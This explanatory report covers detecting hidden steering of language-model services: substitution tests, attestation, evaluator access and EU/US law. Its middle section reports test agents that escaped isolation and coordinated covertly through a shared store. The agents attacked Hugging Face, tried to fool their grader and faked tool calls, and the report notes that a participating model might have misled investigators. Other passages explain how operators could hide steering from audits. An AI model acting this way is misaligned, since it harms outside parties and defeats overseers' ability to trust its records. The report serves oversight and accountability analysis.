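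The test gave false alarms in at most 6.9% of simulated audits on 26 honest services. When a substitute model wrote one answer in ten, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, using 200 requests. An adapted version of the older rank-based test, also using 200 requests, detected none of the cases it was tried on. In one setting, however, the new test never detected the substitute when it was the previous release of the same model. An audit costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes two to eight minutes on one GPU.

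This test is useful and inexpensive, but it measures something narrower than whether an operator slants a model's answers. It treats a provider's default system prompt as a legitimate variation, so passing doesn't show that the prompt is neutral. Its 200 general requests may also miss the one topic that an operator steers. The test also requires the advertised model's weights, so it can't be used on closed models such as Claude.

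*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compares a reseller's answers with those of a trusted service that runs the same model, so it doesn't need the weights. If the trusted service is the developer's own and the developer steers it, a reseller that passes everything through unchanged will match it. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) uses only the reasoning summaries that some services show, and notes that other methods require internal activations, logs or a provider that reports honestly. All of these tests check which model is answering, so an operator that steers the advertised model can pass them.

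### What attestation proves

Attestation gives outsiders evidence from the machine itself, so they don't have to rely on inferences from its outputs. The public can also use the kind of secure enclaves that kept both the weights and the tests confidential in Google's pilot. As in that pilot, the chip signs a hash, or fingerprint, of the software it has loaded, and the user's program compares it with the hash of the approved software. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes two further safeguards. The signed report includes a fresh random number from the party that requested it, so nobody can reuse an old report, and the signature must trace back to the chip's manufacturer.

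*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a design for attesting a language model service. The attested configuration includes the software images, the start-up commands and the storage the service can use. A loader compares the weights with their expected fingerprints before the model starts, and another program checks that the GPU is in its protected mode. If an operator added steering code to this software, its fingerprint would change.

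It would still match if approved software fetched a steering vector from a database after starting. Camargo therefore proposes signing more than the model:

$$R=\mathrm{Sign}_K\big(H(\theta),\,H(\mathcal I),\,H(\mathcal S),\,H(C),\,t\big)$$

$H$ is a hash, and the items are the weights $\theta$, the steering and filtering rules $\mathcal I$, the sampling settings $\mathcal S$, the serving code $C$ and the time $t$. The formula has no separate entry for the system prompt, although Camargo includes it in a longer list later. Leaving it out would be a serious gap, because a hidden instruction is the easiest way to slant an answer. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) closes that gap with a signature that ties together the system prompt, inputs, model and output.

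What an operator can still do depends on what the signature covers:

| Signed items | Remaining ways to slant an answer |
|---|---|
| Weights | Hidden instructions, steering, filters, sampling settings |
| Weights and serving code | Instructions or vectors that the code loads later |
| Weights, code, instructions, vectors and settings | Selected documents added to the prompt, an answer changed on its way to the user |
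| All of these, with each full input and output | A bias in the weights, or a slanted rule that the auditor approved |

Some designs deliberately keep part of the system private. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), every answer comes with a signature showing that it passed through a published safety filter, while the developer's agent stays secret. A user can be sure the filter ran, but the agent could still favour any brand the filter allows.

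A hash also doesn't show whether the software is fair. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that an enclave runs whatever code it receives. Somebody has to read the code, the instructions and the vectors, decide whether they match what the operator tells its users, and publish the approved hashes. The operator could show the contents only to an auditor. Users could then confirm that they are getting the system the auditor approved, but they would have to trust the auditor's judgement.

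Attestation is weakest against a bias in the weights, and an operator could move its steering there. Adding the same vector $\alpha v$ at every token has the same effect as adding a constant to the output of one layer, and the operator can store that constant with the weights. The attestation would then correctly certify the slanted model. But every user of that version would get the same slant, and an auditor could find it by comparing the weights with an earlier release or by testing the model at length. Attestation would guarantee that the public gets the same model that was tested, which is uncertain today because the operator can keep a second copy.

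The burden is mainly on the operator, who needs processors and GPUs with a protected mode and has to get new fingerprints approved whenever the software changes. Users need a program that checks the signatures. It shouldn't come from the operator, whose own app could show a green tick whether or not the signatures were valid.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of governing models in use. It classes inference on trusted hardware as "near-term", meaning that the technology exists but needs two or three years of integration or scaling. The ratings are one researcher's, though a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five. According to Ansari, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents a trusted-hardware inference service for its models.

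Ansari also finds that none of the twenty mechanisms is adequate against a state that runs the model itself and has strong technical means. A state might be able to compel the chip maker or cloud provider whose honesty the signature depends on. It could also refuse to offer attestation, and people with no other chatbot would have to use the service anyway.

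## Who may look inside, and what the law requires

Outsiders can rarely tell from a service's answers whether its model is being steered, so they depend on people who can examine the model's weights, activations and serving code. In late 2026, most of those people work for the developer or need its permission.

### Access by right and by permission

*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts an experiment from the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. In 100 scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, it never did, and in over 80% of them it said it suspected a test. Anthropic's researchers then steered the model away from that suspicion. Steering in some directions made it misbehave in up to 8% or 9% of scenarios, though in most settings the rate stayed between 0% and 5%. Steering in random directions had no such effect. Even the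 highest rate was below the previous model's, which was about 11%. The public knows these figures only because Anthropic chose to publish them.

Users of open-weight models can look inside them without permission if they have the hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so few people can afford to examine it. For closed models, Henry, who builds probes, suggests running a smaller open-weight model on the same inputs and examining its internals. This could show what a conversation is about, but not what an operator has done to the closed model.

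Public institutes rely on agreements for access to models. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST that has since changed its name, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that covered major new models before and after release. Such access doesn't necessarily include the activations. In the enclave pilot with Gemini, Singapore's institute received scores but never held the weights.

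### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Outside investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to leave messages in a shared software store. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks with no solution and were looking for ways to fool the program they believed would score them.

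Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, over 70,000 messages and files from the message board, and free use of an OpenAI model to analyse them. They also interviewed nine researchers. They could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, and they could not query the internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted this model, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

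The agreement covered seven questions. It left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation were adequate. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it allowed the published report to include no more than thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they describe.

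OpenAI also chose the first sample, about 285 transcripts that it found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it gave them 1,196 transcripts that matched a simple search for the message board's address. To check whether this set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. Outsiders can use this method to check whether a company has handed over everything, if two separate records of the same events exist.

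Neither record came from inside the model. Henry searched the investigators' 91 pages for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them, as he had earlier with OpenAI's 51-page report. He infers that, as far as the reports show, nobody read the model's internals during the incident. This doesn't prove that nobody looked. OpenAI mentions using its "latest research techniques" to study millions of runs, but the reviews it describes cover written reasoning, actions and outputs.

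Internal readings might have helped, because the agents had tried to falsify the record. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained faked tool calls, in which the computer ran a different command from the one shown. The investigators also had to leave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. A probe would have given them a check that didn't depend on trusting a second model. Nobody would have needed to store the activations, since anyone with the weights can recompute them from a saved transcript. But many transcripts had small parts missing, so the recomputed activations would have had the same gaps.

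However, OpenAI found that the models were "highly explicit" in their written reasoning about their attempts to deceive, so a lens might have added little. Henry also quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques work poorly with agents, complex environments and long reasoning.

OpenAI also did not act on early warnings. In late May an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the evaluation, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. Better readings would have helped only if someone had been prepared to act on them.

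OpenAI's main remedy for poor visibility is to monitor written reasoning more widely, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a problem surfacing. It says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, expects such monitoring to provide little practical protection, because spotting a problem in one run is easier than raising the right alarm across millions of runs. Probes might suit that task, though they would raise false alarms too.

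### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei pledged to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

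Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may publicly dispute the redactions. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture.

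Neither report mentions activations. Anthropic used the Jacobian lens in its own audit of Claude Opus 4.6, so tools on a par with those of its risk teams could well include it. But the exception for architecture might rule out access to raw activations, because anyone who reads them learns how many layers a model has and how many numbers each layer holds. An interface that returned only scores, like those proposed for secure access, would mostly avoid this problem.

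Anthropic's other evaluators have less access or are less independent. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

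OpenAI followed on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, and the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

| Evaluator | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems |
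| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests, results and safety documents |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | Model internals, through its own interpretability platform |

Of the four sets of terms, only Goodfire's explicitly mention model internals. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models. thezvi says this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns, and its work may well make the models safer. But the only team whose stated job is to read internals will mainly help OpenAI change its models rather than check OpenAI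 on the public's behalf.

Apollo and METR will have access to checkpoints, but whether they can read activations depends on the tools OpenAI lets them run. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use".

Critics say the programme falls short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees at all. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI answers that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

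Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each evaluator and has the final say on much of what they investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms support part of this objection. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The engagements are also short. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, and Apollo's team will stay for four months.

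The scope of the assessments is a bigger limit on detecting undisclosed control. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use". They look for models that deceive or defy their developer. None of the four evaluators has the job of checking whether OpenAI secretly steers the answers the public receives, and thezvi notes that none will check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

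### Two uses of the same model

Suppose an operator uses a probe to block advice on building weapons, and a steering vector on the same model to make the assistant recommend a sponsor's accounting software more often. The operator's published rules forbid weapons advice, but it publishes nothing about the sponsor. Both uses depend on directions in the model's activations, so a law that regulated reading or changing activations in general would treat them alike. Existing rules mostly regulate other things.

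### Bans on purposes

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans certain uses of AI. The most relevant ban covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that materially distort people's behaviour "by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". It applies only if the technique leads people to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm".

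The weapons probe is safe under this rule. It withholds an answer and doesn't trick the user into a decision.

The sponsor's vector meets part of the definition. It is deceptive if users take a paid recommendation for an impartial one, and some of them will buy a product they wouldn't have chosen. But a company that ends up with slightly worse accounting software has hardly suffered significant harm. The ban would fit better if the vector pushed people towards a ruinous loan or an unsuitable medicine. A separate ban in Article 5 covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It also requires significant harm, but it could apply if the operator steered users who were deep in debt most strongly, which would be a version of the personalised steering that Camargo describes.

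According to the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, common and legitimate advertising practices are not in themselves manipulative if they comply with the law. Whether the sponsor's vector complies depends on the disclosure rules.

Article 5 offers poor protection against private censorship. If the operator's gate blocked criticism of a minister instead, the ban would probably not apply, because withholding an answer is hard to describe as a technique that distorts a decision. European law at least doesn't require such a gate, whereas China's measures order providers to shape their outputs politically.

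### Duties to disclose

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since August 2026. It requires providers to make sure people know "that they are interacting with an AI system", unless this is obvious, and to mark generated content so that software can recognise it. An assistant that calls itself an AI and marks its text meets both duties even if it favours the sponsor. The article doesn't require the operator to disclose filters, hidden instructions or steering, so it covers neither use.

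Advertising law is much more useful. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are always unfair to consumers. One is showing search results "without clearly disclosing any paid advertisement" or payment for a higher ranking. The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence of products "irrespective of the technological means used". Paid promotion through a steering vector would therefore have to be disclosed, just like a paid place in a list, provided that a chatbot's recommendation counts as a search result.

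The directive also forbids traders to hide their commercial intent when the context doesn't make it clear and the omission is likely to affect a consumer's decision. These rules protect consumers, so they would cover a person buying software for household accounts but generally not a business. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce", which is broad enough to cover a hidden sponsor.

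The operator could comply with these rules and keep the vector if the assistant labelled the recommendation as paid. The weapons probe isn't advertising, and the operator has published its rule, so the probe carries little risk of a breach. The operator might be in breach if the gate showed users a message that the model lacked the information, because that would be a false statement about the product.

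The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users identify "that the information is an advertisement" and on whose behalf the platform shows it. Its definition of a platform covers services that store users' information and spread it to the public, which fits a social network much better than a private conversation with a chatbot. An assistant that searches the web may count as a search engine instead. If it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and the Commission designates it as a very large search engine, the company must pay for independent audits every year. The Commission can also order the company to give access to, and explain, "its databases and algorithms". This power covers the service as the public uses it, so it could include the code that adds the sponsor's vector.

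### Access for evaluators and the Commission

The AI Act also imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful models. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. Signatories agree to have independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons. Exceptions apply, for instance when a provider has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

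After release, signatories are to give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The evaluators can compare answers to weapons questions with and without the probe. However, the provider may give this access through an API, which lets evaluators send inputs and receive outputs but need not show them any activations.

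The Commission's powers go further. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, and Article 92 lets it request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The phrase "further appropriate technical means" seems wide enough to include activations, although the article doesn't mention them. The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

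The Commission may use this power when the documents it has received are not enough to judge whether a provider complies, or to investigate systemic risks. A weak weapons probe would be a good reason to use it, but a sponsored recommendation for accounting software would not, because a general-purpose model has no duty to be neutral between brands. To investigate the recommendation, the Commission would first need grounds to suspect a breach of another rule, such as Article 5. When the same company provides both the model and the chatbot built on it, the Commission's AI Office can supervise the chatbot as well as examine the model's weights.

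These rules mostly apply once a product reaches the market. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point, and Küsters argues that the Act's duty to report incidents therefore probably doesn't cover the Hugging Face attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* also says that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the attack. The exemption wouldn't protect the operator with the sponsor's vector, because that vector is used on answers to the public.

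### Audits

In the United States, the most prominent commitment to audits is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed an accord at the White House. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which appears to be a republished CNBC article, the accord encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI describes its part as "independent assessments of our safety controls" and presents its embedded evaluators as a way to provide them.

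An auditor could ask to test the weapons probe because it is a safety control. But a company could pass a thorough audit of its safety controls while the sponsor's vector, which isn't a safety control, ran on every answer. A company that broke the accord would face embarrassment but no penalty under it.

State legislation, such as Illinois's SB 315, can make audits compulsory. How well those audits protect against hidden steering would depend on what the auditor has to examine. An auditor who checks a developer's plans for preventing disasters has no more reason to look for a sponsor than an auditor working under the accord.

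California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, though it doesn't require outside evaluation. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about those risks and how the developer manages them. The operator could violate this rule if it claimed that its weapons probe covered all traffic when it had switched the probe off for some customers.

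### Whether anyone could prove it

A breach involving the weapons probe would probably be easier to prove. Evaluators could send the service weapons requests and count how many it answered. For most purposes, they wouldn't need to know what caused a refusal. If the service regularly gave weapons advice, the operator's claim to block it would be false.

The sponsor's vector is harder to prove because the answers could have come from an honest model with the same preference. An authority would have to combine several kinds of evidence:

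| Evidence | Who could get it | What it would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of repeated questions | Anyone with an account | The service favours the brand, or its preference has changed |
| Contracts and payments | A consumer authority, the FTC or a court | Somebody paid for prominence |
| The vector and the serving code | The Commission in some cases, a court, the operator's staff | How the operator changed the answers |
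| Internal messages | A court, an investigator with legal powers, the operator's staff | Who ordered the change and why |

In an advertising law case, the payment may matter more than the vector. An authority that found a contract to pay for prominence and a matching rise in recommendations would have a strong case without examining the model's activations. If the operator were favouring its own product, there would be no such contract, and the authority would need the code or the messages.

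The authority also needs a reason to start looking. The FTC has opened an industry-wide probe of AI companies, and California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. The FTC and California can both demand internal records, but they acted after failures became public, and a vector that works as intended causes no such failure.

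That leaves employees as the most likely source of a first tip. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.
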